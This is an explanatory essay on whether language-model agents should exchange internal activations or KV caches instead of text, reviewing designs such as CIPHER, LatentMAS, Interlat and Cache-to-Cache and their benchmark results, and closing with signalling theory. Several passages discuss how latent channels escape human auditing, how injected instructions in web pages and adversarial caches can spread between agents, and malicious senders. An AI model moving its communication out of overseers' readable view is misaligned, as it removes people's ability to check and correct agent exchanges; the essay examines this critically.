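# Should AI Agents Pass Each Other Raw Activations Instead of Words?

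## How one language model can send a message to another

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent is such a model set to work on a task, usually with instructions, documents and some tools. When several agents share a task, one normally writes down what it found and the next reads it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that the first model instead pass on some of the numbers it computed while reading, which the second model uses directly in its own computation. This may be faster and may lose less information, but the second model, or a person, can inspect a message in words and refuse it.

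*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a question about the highest point in each of the five largest US states. One Wikipedia article names the states, and five more give the elevations. Three agents read two articles each, and a fourth puts the answer together (Alaska 20,310 feet, Texas 8,751, and so on). Each of the first three can write the fourth a summary. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, reading the articles and writing the three summaries took a median of 73.2 seconds over 50 such questions. A summary may also leave out the one figure that the fourth agent needs. Alternatively, each reader can send the internal record it built up while reading, so it doesn't have to write anything, but that record is much larger than the articles themselves.

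### Inside the model

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The vocabulary of the Qwen model family has 151,646 tokens, according to the *Key Concepts* page of Qwen's documentation. Each token has a fixed position in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up a row in a large table. That row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. In Qwen3-8B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, according to the configuration file Qwen publishes for the model. Context doesn't affect this lookup, so the word "bank" gets the same embedding whether it means the side of a river or a business that holds money.

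Most large language models are transformers, which add context to the lists by passing them through a stack of similar processing steps, called layers. Qwen3-8B has 36. Each layer takes the list at each position in the text, adds something to it and passes on a list of the same length. The list that a layer produces at a given position is called an activation, or hidden state. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), activations in the early layers mostly represent the token at that position, while those near the top usually represent the token that is likely to come next.

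Each layer has one component that processes every position separately and another, attention, that alone moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why attention is needed with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. To represent "it" properly, a model must draw on the earlier words, some more than others.

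Attention does this with three shorter lists, which the layer computes from the activation at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the layer compares the query there with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, so that a good match gives a high score. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

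weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax( *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* )

output(*i*) = sum over *j* of weight(*i*, *j*) × *v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. In the chicken sentence, the model would give "chicken" and "road" large weights when processing "it", and would use their values to compute the activation for "it".

When a model reads from left to right, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as new tokens arrive. The model stores them in memory, in the KV cache (K for keys, V for values), instead of recomputing them each time. For each new token, it computes a query, key and value at every layer and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. The cache is all that the model carries forward from the text it has processed, so a second instance of the same model can continue from where the first stopped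 if it receives a copy.

### A message in words

Suppose the sender has read its articles and is starting its summary. It compares the activation at the last position of the last layer with a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a later draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The system then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it appends "all" to the text, and the model runs through every layer again to get probabilities for the next token. A 200-token summary takes 200 such passes, one after another, and they take up most of the time.

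The receiver looks up each token of the finished text in its own embedding table and passes the embeddings through its own layers. This phase, known as prefill, is faster than generating the text, because the receiver already has the whole message and can process all the positions in parallel. It produces the receiver's own activations, keys and values for the sender's words. The sender's internal state reaches the receiver only through the choice of tokens. The two models can be of different sizes and come from different companies, and a person who reads the message sees everything that passed between them.

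A message in words loses any information that the choice of tokens leaves out. Once the sender outputs "all", the message doesn't include the 33 percent probability it gave to "the", or show whether "all" had a probability of 44 percent or 99 percent. This loss is the main argument against words in Ramesh and Li (2025), *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*. They add that the middle layers hold facts about the people and things in a text that the last layers drop, because those facts do not help to predict the next token.

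The sender can write more than one token, which weakens the argument. It can write "probably", or list two possibilities and say which is more likely. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of these methods, grants that a longer message can encode more, but argues that messages are limited in length in practice, and that doubts, alternatives and small details tend to get left out first. This seems a fairer account, since words can carry much of what the sender computed, but only slowly and only if the sender writes it down.

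### How much each kind of message can hold

The sizes of a token and an internal state can be compared in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A token is one item chosen from a list of *N*, so it conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. The size of an internal state is the count of its numbers multiplied by 16, because Qwen3-8B stores each number in 16 bits. The attention component keeps eight separate sets of keys and values in every layer, and each key and each value is 128 numbers long.

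| What the receiver gets | Calculation for Qwen3-8B | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One token | log₂ 151,936 | about 17 |
| One activation | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| The KV cache for one position | 36 layers × 8 sets × 128 × 2 × 16 | 1,179,648 |

(The configuration file allows for slightly more tokens than the documentation lists. This makes no difference to the 17 bits.)

A single activation takes up at least as much space as about 3,800 tokens. The last row of the table is 144 KiB, the figure Rossi and colleagues report. In their main test, each reader had at least 40,000 tokens of articles, so at that size per token its full cache would take up about 5.5 GiB. Three such caches filled so much of the receiver's context window that it had too little space left to produce an answer on any task. Much of the research on these methods is about sending less.

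These figures are upper limits, and real messages convey much less. A token conveys 17 bits only when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The choice among four unequally likely options in the textbook example conveys 1.75 bits on average.

The internal states fall even further short of their capacity. A model computes its activations and its cache from the tokens it has been given, and a second copy of the model would compute the same ones from the same tokens. The states therefore give that copy no information that the tokens would not. In one of Ramesh and Li's tests, the sender's whole input is "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver has to name the country Alice is in. The input is about ten tokens long, so it can hold at most some 170 bits, even though the activation occupies thousands. Likewise, a 5.5 GiB cache computed from 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia holds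 no more information about them than the tokens themselves, which would fit in 86 kilobytes. The cache does save the receiver from processing the articles again. It is also more complete than a summary, since nobody had to decide in advance which elevations to mention.

There is direct evidence that a receiver can use the content of the cache it is sent. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, swapped the caches in a working system. In one experiment, only the sender saw four facts, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up signal word, and the receiver had to pick the name that went with a given word. With the right cache, a receiver running Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache built from facts that could not help, it scored between 23 and 25 percent, about what guessing among four options gives.

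The researchers then tested the receiver on school mathematics and science questions, which it could attempt without help. Replacing the right cache with one from a different question changed the score by at most 2.8 percentage points. On a set of medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache lowered it by 0.4. The receiver did better with a well-formed cache than with an empty one, but which question the cache came from hardly mattered. If a system sends a million bits per position and scores higher than before, the higher score alone doesn't show that the information in those bits caused the improvement.

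### Messages without words

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, distinguish the explicit space of tokens, which people can read, from the latent space of continuous numbers in which a model computes. A latent message stays in the latent space. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes three kinds of design. An embedding message replaces each chosen token with a blend of all the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, so where the model would have chosen "all", the blend also includes "the" and "your". An activation message takes one or more of the lists of numbers produced by the sender's layers and puts them into the receiver's layers. A KV cache message gives the receiver the sender's stored keys and values, from some or all layers, so the receiver can attend to text it has not processed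 itself.

These kinds of message enter the receiver's computation at different points. Blended embeddings enter at the input, as words do, and pass through every layer. Ramesh and Li stop the receiver after its 26th layer, replace the activation at its last position with the sender's, and let the remaining layers run. A transferred cache goes where the receiver stores what it has computed from earlier text. *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting caches from tampering, describes the receiver as continuing as if it had produced the contents itself.

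The numbers mean the same thing in two copies of one model, but different models need a link, a function that translates the sender's states into a form the receiver can use. Ramesh and Li's link is a single table of multipliers, fitted on 3,072 ordinary sentences. Matching the length of the models' lists of numbers is easy, but Liu warns that two models can encode quite different features in lists of identical shape.

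### Three tests

Most research on latent messages measures speed and accuracy, usually with a sender that is working as intended. Those measurements don't show what happens when the sender is wrong or someone has tampered with it, but three tests provide some evidence.

The form of a message may affect whether the receiver can reject bad input. Agents misread documents, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. People have mental mechanisms for deciding what to believe of what others tell them, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. When a model receives a claim in words, such as "Texas, 8,751 feet", the claim appears in its input as text from another agent, and the model can compare it with other evidence. When a model receives a cache, nothing marks where the sender's contribution ends and the receiver's own reading begins unless the designers add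 a label. The receiver may still reject a bad cache, and models may be poor at rejecting bad messages in words. Both possibilities need to be tested by experiment.

The methods also differ in how errors spread. Receivers often become senders, so an early mistake can travel down a whole chain of agents. When each agent writes a fresh summary, a false statement survives only if every agent repeats it. An agent may drop or correct the statement, though it may equally well add a mistake of its own. An agent that forwards its full cache forwards the error too. Liu counts this among the recurring failures of such systems, in which stale or adversarial numbers from one session can influence later sessions without leaving a readable trace.

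The last criterion is auditability, which means that people can check the exchange. Written messages also serve as a log. The log may be incomplete, because an agent can leave out what led it to a conclusion, but anyone can compare the elevation given for Texas with the article it came from. If the agents pass 5.5 GiB of keys and values instead, a person needs a tool that turns the numbers back into words just to find the claim about Texas, and then has to trust the tool.

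## Proposals for sending internal states and the gains they report

Most researchers who propose latent messages accept that people can check words more easily, but they object that words lose information and take more computation and time. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) make the most general form of this objection in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* They argue that human language, which suits human minds, differs in structure from the long lists of numbers a model works with, and that converting one into the other loses information and makes agents' behavior drift. They add that today's models have no built-in way to keep to a role, recognize the limits of a task or track how agents depend on each other. They want researchers to consider training models for coordination from the start.

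The mismatch is also a drawback of latent messages. A model learns to use its activations by predicting text, and in training it normally receives only token embeddings as input. The receiver may therefore never have learned to use an activation as input, even one from a later layer of the same model. Much of the work in the designs below addresses this problem.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how information can be lost when agents communicate in words. One agent writes code and tells another where in a document to put a piece of text. Its instruction doesn't make clear that a certain symbol separates paragraphs, so the second agent puts the text in the wrong place. A clearer instruction would also have solved this. The paper also measures the delay when a very small model writes an 80-token analysis for another. Writing the analysis took 1,312 of the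 exchange's 1,596 milliseconds.

Sending numbers takes time as well. Liu gives a condition for when a latent message is faster:

time saved > setup time + *S*/*B* + alignment time + insertion time

Here *S* is the size of the message and *B* is the speed of the connection. The time saved is the time the sender would have spent writing text and the receiver would have spent processing it. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the 5.5 GiB cache from the Wikipedia example would take about 4.7 seconds to send, and the cache for a 200-token text would take about 0.025 seconds. Two agents on the same chip may not need to copy anything.

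Some supporters expect far larger savings. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove that reasoning in internal states can be up to 377 times as efficient as reasoning in text for Qwen3-8B. This is an upper limit, like the bit counts for tokens and caches, and the proof assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Their system ran about four times as fast as a team that used words.

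### Averaging the candidate words

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, proposed one of the earliest designs, called CIPHER. Their agents debate a question for several rounds, and each revises its answer after receiving the other's. CIPHER sends embedding messages, so each position holds the probability-weighted blend of all the candidates' embeddings:

message(*t*) = sum over *i* of *p*ᵢ(*t*) × *e*ᵢ

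Here *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability of token *i* at step *t*, and *e*ᵢ is its embedding. Suppose the sender has written "The highest point in Texas is Guadalupe" and has three candidates for the next word. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding in this example has two numbers instead of thousands.

| Candidate | Probability | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.6 | (2, 1) | (1.2, 0.6) |
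| Mountain | 0.3 | (1, 3) | (0.3, 0.9) |
| Pass | 0.1 | (4, 0) | (0.4, 0.0) |
| Message | | | (1.9, 1.5) |

A message in words would give the receiver "Peak", or (2, 1), however sure the sender was. CIPHER sends (1.9, 1.5), which is still closest to "Peak" but is shifted toward "Mountain". The sender appends this vector to its input and computes the next one, stopping when a new vector is closest to the token that marks the end of a text. The receiver gets the embeddings of the question followed by the whole sequence of vectors. At the end of the debate, the system replaces each vector with its nearest token to produce a readable answer.

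Pham and colleagues chose an average because a model might not be able to use vectors that lie outside the range of ordinary embeddings. But the receiver can't in general recover the probabilities from the average. There are tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand numbers in an embedding, so many different sets of probabilities give the same average.

The main tests used Meta's LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B, which were among the largest open models of 2023. (The number in a model's name usually gives its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) When two copies of LLaMA2-70B debated for three rounds, they scored 85.0 percent on arithmetic with CIPHER and 81.1 percent with words. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, they scored 66.0 and 64.8 percent, a difference of two or three questions out of 200.

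The gains shrink further against a simpler method, which has one model answer five times and takes the most common answer. On high-school mathematics, this voting method scored 41.3 percent and CIPHER 41.5. Both methods produced five responses per question, and the researchers tuned the randomness of the models' choices separately for each method. Of the comparisons here, this one comes closest to equal compute. Ramesh and Li point out that CIPHER saves no computation, because the sender computes one average for each token it would have written.

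One experiment supports the idea that the average helps by preserving the sender's uncertainty. Arithmetic scores stayed close to those of full CIPHER when the system used averages only where the sender was uncertain and ordinary tokens elsewhere, but fell sharply when it used averages only where the sender was confident.

CIPHER can also connect different models if they share a vocabulary, by using the sender's probabilities to weight the receiver's embeddings. In debates with LLaMA2-70B, the weaker LLaMA-65B improved on arithmetic from 35.0 to 62.5 percent with CIPHER, and from 32.5 to 60.5 percent when the models debated in words. With either form of message, nearly all of its improvement came from having a stronger partner.

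### Merging activations

Ramesh and Li's sender doesn't generate anything. It processes its prompt up to layer *k* and stops. The receiver does the same with its own prompt up to layer *j*. Each now has an activation at the last position, *a* for the sender and *b* for the receiver, and a function *f* combines them:

- sum: *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b*
- mean: *f*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*) / 2
- replacement: *f*(*a*, *b*) = *a*

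The result replaces *b*, and the receiver continues from layer *j* + 1. Ramesh and Li tried every pair of layers from 1 to 30 on two small games, and replacement after layer 26 in both models worked best. They suggest that a sum has about twice the magnitude of a normal activation, so the later layers get an input unlike any they received in training. The receiver also loses little through replacement, because the rest of its prompt is still available at the earlier positions.

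In one of the games, the receiver has to name the country Alice is in. With two copies of LLaMA-3.2-3B and 100 questions, the receiver scored 0 percent without a message, 69 percent with a message in words and 78 percent with the activation. A single model given both prompts scored 84 percent. In the other game, the receiver picks a company to invest in, but only the sender has the tip sheet. The same models scored 74.3 percent with words and 90.0 percent with the activation. These results suggest that a single activation can convey one short fact.

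For the reasoning tests, both agents had the same question, with LLaMA-3.2-3B as the sender and LLaMA-3.1-8B as the receiver. Each subject had 100 questions, and the results were compared with those of a two-round debate in words. Ramesh and Li's headline gain of up to 27.0 percent is a relative gain from formal logic, where the score rose 10 percentage points, from 37 to 47 percent. On GSM8K, the debate scored higher, 75 to 64. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, passing activations scored higher than the debate in 48 subjects.

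Some of the scores for single models are suspiciously low. LLaMA-3.1-8B got 20 percent on professional law, and the 3B model got 0, although guessing among four options would give about 25. The test counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the expected answer, so many answers probably failed on format. An intervention that makes the receiver answer in the expected form could raise its score without giving it useful information.

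Ramesh and Li report these results at less than a quarter of the compute of the debate. Their formula for the compute of a text exchange treats every new token as a fresh pass over the whole prompt, but a model with a KV cache processes each token only once. For two models of the same size, with a prompt, message and answer of 200 tokens each, a rough count of token positions under their formula gives an activation message about a third of the compute of a written one. With caches, the text exchange processes 1,000 positions and the activation exchange at most 600, a saving of at least 40 percent. The sender also avoids 200 passes that would have to run one after another, which reduces delay by more than the count suggests.

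### Sending a sequence of states

A single activation may be too little for a long plan. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, describe Interlat, which sends one activation for each token of a message. The sender writes a plan as usual. For each of the *L* tokens, the system saves the last-layer activation from which the model chose it:

*H* = [*h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*_L]

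A small trained network, called an adapter, rescales these states. The system puts them between two marker tokens in the receiver's input, where the embeddings of the written plan would otherwise go. The receiver also needs training to use them. Du and colleagues minimize a sum of three terms:

loss = task + λ₁ × separation + λ₂ × alignment

The task term is low when the receiver predicts the right response. The separation term is low when swapping in a message from another task changes the receiver's predictions a lot, which pushes the receiver to use the message's content. A receiver could also lower this term by producing odd tokens, so the alignment term keeps its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. Training on states alone is unstable, so the system replaces a varying share of them with ordinary embeddings of the plan.

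The main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with at most 20 steps per task. With Qwen2.5-7B, Interlat completed 70.5 percent of tasks of a familiar kind. Replacing the latent message with the written plan lowered that to 64.3 percent. A model trained fully on written plans, which is a fairer comparison, reached 67.1 percent. On unfamiliar tasks, the two models were half a point apart, and with LLaMA-3.1-8B the gap was less than a tenth of a point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model trained on written plans scored 38.4 percent and Interlat 36.9 percent, although Interlat did slightly better on the hardest problems.

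The full-length version saves little time because the sender writes the whole plan before sending its states. Du and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 24 times for a compressed version that sends as few as eight states. They present Interlat as a feasibility study and left out tools, document search and longer discussions.

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends a similar message without any training. Its agents are all copies of one model, so it doesn't need to translate between models, but it still has to translate from the model's last layer to its input. In Qwen3-4B, last-layer activations have about 140 times the magnitude of embeddings.

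StateBridge takes the activations at the last 64 positions of the sender's message, and the ordinary embeddings of the same 64 tokens. It centers both sets of points at zero and rescales them so that neither is stretched in any direction. Then it finds the rotation *Q* that brings the activations, *S*, closest to the embeddings, *R*:

minimize ‖*SQ* − *R*‖² subject to *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*

The condition ensures that *Q* preserves distances and angles. StateBridge then shifts and scales the rotated points to match the center and spread of the embeddings, and rescales each vector to the average embedding length. It moves each vector 30 percent of the way toward the nearest token embedding, then places the 64 vectors before the receiver's prompt.

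Peng and colleagues tested StateBridge in a chain of four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge) on up to eight benchmarks. With Qwen3-32B, average accuracy was 81.0 percent with StateBridge and 78.1 percent with words. Across four models, StateBridge beat the best alternative by an average of 2.4 to 2.9 points. It improves accuracy, but the sender still has to write its message.

It isn't clear how much information these vectors carry beyond the tokens themselves. If the system fits the rotation to a single message, it has only 64 points in a space of 2,560 dimensions, so a rotation can bring the rescaled activations almost exactly onto the embeddings if few tokens repeat. The receiver would then get little more than the end of the written message. In their main set of variants, Peng and colleagues tested random noise, which lowered the average with Qwen3-4B from 82.4 to 48.8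 percent, but not the ordinary embeddings of the same 64 tokens.

In one example, a receiver restated a medical plan from 16 vectors and mentioned koilonychia, or spoon-shaped nails, a term absent from the 16 tokens. But those tokens included the name of the diagnosis, Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and the receiver could have learned in training that koilonychia is one of its signs.

### Reasoning without words and handing over the cache

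In LatentMAS, the system that Zou and colleagues built, only the last agent writes anything. An agent processes its prompt and takes the last-layer activation *h* at the final position. It then converts *h* into something like an embedding and uses it as its next input:

*e* = *h* *W*ₐ, where *W*ₐ ≈ *W*ₒᵤₜ⁺ *W*ᵢₙ

*W*ᵢₙ is the model's embedding table, and *W*ₒᵤₜ is the table it uses to turn an activation into token scores. The superscript ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse, which reverses a table as closely as possible. *W*ₐ maps each token's row in the output table as closely as possible to the same token's row in the embedding table. The system computes *W*ₐ once, without training. On three tasks, leaving it out lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 percent.

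The agent repeats this for up to 80 steps, adding keys and values to its cache each time. It then hands over the cache from every layer, which covers both its prompt and its wordless reasoning. The next agent puts this cache in front of its own. In a chain of four agents, the last can attend to everything the other three read and computed. Zou and colleagues prove that receiving the cache is equivalent to receiving the earlier agent's outputs directly, so the handoff loses no information, though the reasoning may still be wrong.

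The experiments arranged agents either as a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver, or as specialists in mathematics, science and code that report to a summarizer. The main models were Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, tested on nine benchmarks. The advertised 14.6 percent gain in accuracy is the chain's average improvement over a single model. Compared with teams that write to each other, the average gains were 2.8 percent for the chain and 4.6 percent for the specialists. Individual results can depend on very few problems. The AIME 2024 competition has only 30, so a gain of 3.4 points there means one more problem solved.

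The savings are much larger. LatentMAS was about four times as fast as teams using words and generated 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, a single model took 449 seconds and scored 81.1 percent, a text team took 1,739 seconds and scored 92.3 percent, and LatentMAS took 543 seconds and scored 93.8 percent. If a team is worth using, this is a strong argument for having its members exchange internal states instead of text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* sends the cache of only one layer, which reduces the data by a factor of 28 to 36, with accuracy comparable to that of text teams.

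Other researchers have confirmed the speed gains more clearly than the accuracy gains. In *LatCom*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods under the same conditions, with three specialists and a receiver. Over seven benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, text teams averaged 75.6 percent and LatentMAS averaged 75.9. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 79.2 and 79.6. Interlat, which they retrained, averaged about a point below text with both models. Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had no obvious reason to favor text over LatentMAS.

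Peng and colleagues found that LatentMAS scored lower than text on two models. With OLMo3-7B, a model from outside the Qwen family, teams using text averaged 73.9 percent and teams using LatentMAS averaged 55.1. With Qwen3-32B, the averages were 78.1 and 76.4. They attribute this to differences in layer structure between models, but the agents in each test were all copies of one model, so their layers matched. It seems more likely that feeding activations back as inputs works better in some models than in others. For Qwen3-4B, every baseline score they list is identical to the one Zou and colleagues published, which suggests that Peng and colleagues copied those scores. The tests on OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-32B are the new evidence.

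### Connecting different models

Copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, so a team may gain more from combining different models. That takes a link. The simplest link is a fitted table like Ramesh and Li's. They gave both models the same *N* sentences and recorded the activation at the end of each, *y*ᵢ from the sender and *z*ᵢ from the receiver. They then chose the table *W* that minimizes the average squared error:

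error = (1/*N*) × sum over *i* of ‖*z*ᵢ − *W* *y*ᵢ‖²

The system multiplies the sender's activation by *W* before passing it to the receiver. *W* is a table of about 12.6 million entries. Each of the 3,072 sentences supplied one pair, and the sender's activations have 3,072 numbers, so this is barely enough data to determine the table. The link raised the score on professional law from 30 to 45 percent, but it lowered the scores on high-school psychology from 85 to 70 percent and on formal logic from 47 to 35 percent. Ramesh and Li suspect that the results varied because the sentences resembled some subjects more than others.

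They also passed activations between models from different families with no link. For all three such pairs, activations matched or beat debate in words on both tests, biographies and GSM8K, but sometimes the receiver still did worse than it did alone. Gemma-2-2B scored 83.0 percent on writing factual biographies by itself, and 73.0 percent after receiving an activation from Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

Cache-to-Cache, or C2C, uses a larger link and doesn't overwrite the receiver's state. Fu and colleagues first gave a model worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model scored 62.3 percent, compared with 58.4 percent when it was never given the examples and 63.4 percent when it kept the full cache. Most of the benefit had moved into the question's keys and values. C2C tries to use another model to improve the receiver's cache in the same way.

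Both models process the same question. The system has to match up their tokens, since the models may divide the text differently, so for each of the receiver's tokens it finds the sender's token that covers most of the same characters. It matches layers from the top down, last with last. Then a trained network, the fuser, computes an addition to the receiver's cache at each layer *n*:

new cache(*n*) = receiver's cache(*n*) + *F*ₙ(receiver's cache(*n*), sender's cache(*m*))

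Here *m* is the sender's matching layer. The fuser *F*ₙ combines the two caches and weights the result according to the input. A learned gate switches the addition on or off for each layer. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 general examples and left both models unchanged. When the link replaced the receiver's own cache with a translation of the sender's, the average score over four benchmarks was 20.7 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for the full design.

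Most tests used Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, which is tiny by current standards. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the receiver scored 41.0 percent on a corrected version of MMLU when it got a message in words and 42.9 percent with C2C, compared with 35.5 percent on its own. The text exchange took 1.52 seconds per question, and C2C took 0.40. Averaged over the four benchmarks, C2C beat words by 3.1 to 5.4 points, depending on the sender. The largest speed-up was 14.4 times, with a sender that often failed to follow its instructions and wrote far too much.

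In another test, Fu and colleagues trained a fuser with Qwen3-0.6B as both sender and receiver, so the sender had no information that the receiver lacked. This setup achieved 85 to 90 percent of C2C's gain over the receiver alone on each of the four benchmarks. Most of the gain must therefore come from the trained fuser and a second pass through a cache, and only the rest from the other model. The fuser has 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the receiver. The text exchange had no such training, so the comparison between C2C and text is also unequal.

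C2C is also hard to scale, because each link needs its own training and the amount of training grows with the number of models. Fu and colleagues note that gains are smaller for larger receivers, whose knowledge already overlaps more with the sender's, and that an inaccurate sender can mislead the receiver. Interlat has also worked across model families. After training on messages from Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B completed 71.0 percent of familiar household tasks, about the same as with messages from its own family. Accuracy tests don't measure whether a link weakens a model's safety training.

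### What the comparisons hold equal

| Design | Sender and receiver | Score in words → latent score (%) | Time or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER (Pham and colleagues) | two LLaMA2-70B | arithmetic: 81.1 → 85.0 | same number of responses |
| Activation merging (Ramesh and Li) | LLaMA 3B to 8B | formal logic: 37 → 47; GSM8K: 75 → 64 | under a quarter of the compute, by their count |
| Interlat (Du and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | household tasks: 67.1 → 70.5 | sender writes the plan first |
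| StateBridge (Peng and colleagues) | four Qwen3-32B | average of eight tests: 78.1 → 81.0 | sender writes the message first |
| LatentMAS (Zou and colleagues) | four Qwen3-8B | GSM8K: 92.3 → 93.8 | about 3 times as fast |
| C2C (Fu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | corrected MMLU: 41.0 → 42.9 | about 4 times as fast |

The rows don't form a ranking, since the models, tasks and hardware all differ. Only CIPHER's comparison comes close to equal compute. Activation merging, LatentMAS and C2C use less compute when answering than the text methods they are compared with, which makes any gain in accuracy more impressive. But Interlat and C2C need extra training, and the tables leave out the compute it takes. A fuller test would give the text team and the latent team the same amount of compute, and let a single model use that amount to generate several answers and take a vote. Pham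 and colleagues did include a vote, and it closed much of the gap.

The models tested are small. The largest, CIPHER's 70-billion-parameter model, dates from 2023, and most later work uses models with between half a billion and 14 billion parameters. Larger models may write better messages and so gain less from sending internal states, as the shrinking gains in C2C suggest, although StateBridge kept its lead at 32 billion parameters. Nobody has published these tests on the strongest commercial models, and outsiders can't run them, because the companies that sell access to those models don't expose their activations or caches.

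On this evidence, sending internal states saves time whenever the sender can avoid writing, and the savings can be large. Averaged over several benchmarks, accuracy is usually a few points higher than with words, though Zhang and colleagues found almost no gain when they reran LatentMAS. Single tests have shown larger gains, such as 10 points on formal logic and almost 16 in the tip-sheet game, but those two tests each had 100 questions or fewer.

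### What systems use today

Companies already transfer KV caches between machines, but they do it to run models efficiently rather than to pass messages between agents. Mooncake, the system that serves Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot, processes prompts on some machines and sends the cache to others that generate the answers. Both groups of machines run the same model on the same request. Fu and colleagues cite Mooncake among several systems that save computation by reusing caches, for example when many requests contain the same document. The open-source serving program vLLM can also keep and reuse the cache for an opening that several prompts share. DroidSpeak, a research system, extends cache reuse to different models fine-tuned from the same original.

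Liu separates this kind of reuse from latent messages meant to improve collaboration. In ordinary reuse, the cache replaces a text the operator also has, so the operator can still read what the model was given. LatentMAS uses much the same method, but its cache also contains reasoning that no agent wrote down.

There is no public evidence of a commercial product in which different agents send each other latent messages. The eighteen works compared in Liu's survey, which has a July 2026 cut-off, are all research papers. A company that runs its own models could use such messages internally without announcing it. Agents from different companies would need access to each other's internal states and a link for each pair of models.

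The common protocols for agents don't provide for sending internal states. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 so that agents from different developers can work together. Fu and colleagues describe both as text-level interfaces, in which one model generates a message token by token and another takes it as input.

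## Why receivers of messages need filters, in theory

Most experiments so far have used cooperative senders, although *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies malicious ones. Biologists, economists and psychologists who study communication more often assume that the sender may gain by misleading the receiver. Their work explains why receivers need a way to reject messages, and it gives some reason to expect that models will be worse at rejecting false messages when the messages aren't in words.

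### Signals have to benefit both sides

Sperber (2001), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Testimony and Argumentation*, argues that communication can last only if both sides gain from it in the long run, though their interests don't have to coincide. If signals usually harmed the animals that responded to them, natural selection would favor animals that ignored them, and then sending signals would bring no benefit either. Sperber considers two earlier views too extreme. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid believed that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, while the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that the main function of an animal signal is to manipulate the receiver.

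*Animal signals* (Krebs and Dawkins, 1984) added the receiver's side to the theory. Animals benefit from predicting what others will do. If dogs bare their teeth before they bite, a rival that notices can back off in time. But a dog can then drive rivals away by baring its teeth without intending to bite. A receiver's skill at reading others thus gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system." Krebs and Dawkins expected conflicting interests to produce an arms race between manipulative signalers and skeptical receivers, and shared interests to produce quiet signals that take little energy, which they called conspiratorial whispers.

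Sperber, a cognitive scientist, sets out the payoffs for a single message between people:

| | Receiver trusts | Receiver distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Sender is truthful | both gain | sender loses, receiver gains nothing |
| Sender is untruthful | sender gains, receiver loses | sender loses, receiver gains nothing |

The sender's payoff depends only on whether the receiver trusts the message, while the receiver's also depends on whether the message is true. Neither side has a strategy that is always best. Receivers who believe everything invite deception, but they would learn nothing from others if they believed nothing. Sperber concludes that receivers do best when they adjust their trust to the sender, the situation and the topic.

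### When believing everything pays

Some made-up numbers show how much a receiver can gain from being selective. Suppose that believing a true message gains the receiver 1, believing a false one costs it 3, and ignoring a message has no effect. If a share *p* of the messages is true, a receiver that believes all of them gains on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

per message. This is positive only if more than 75 percent of messages are true.

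Now give the receiver a filter that lets through 90 percent of true messages and 30 percent of false ones. Its average gain becomes

0.9*p* × 1 − 0.3(1 − *p*) × 3 = 1.8*p* − 0.9

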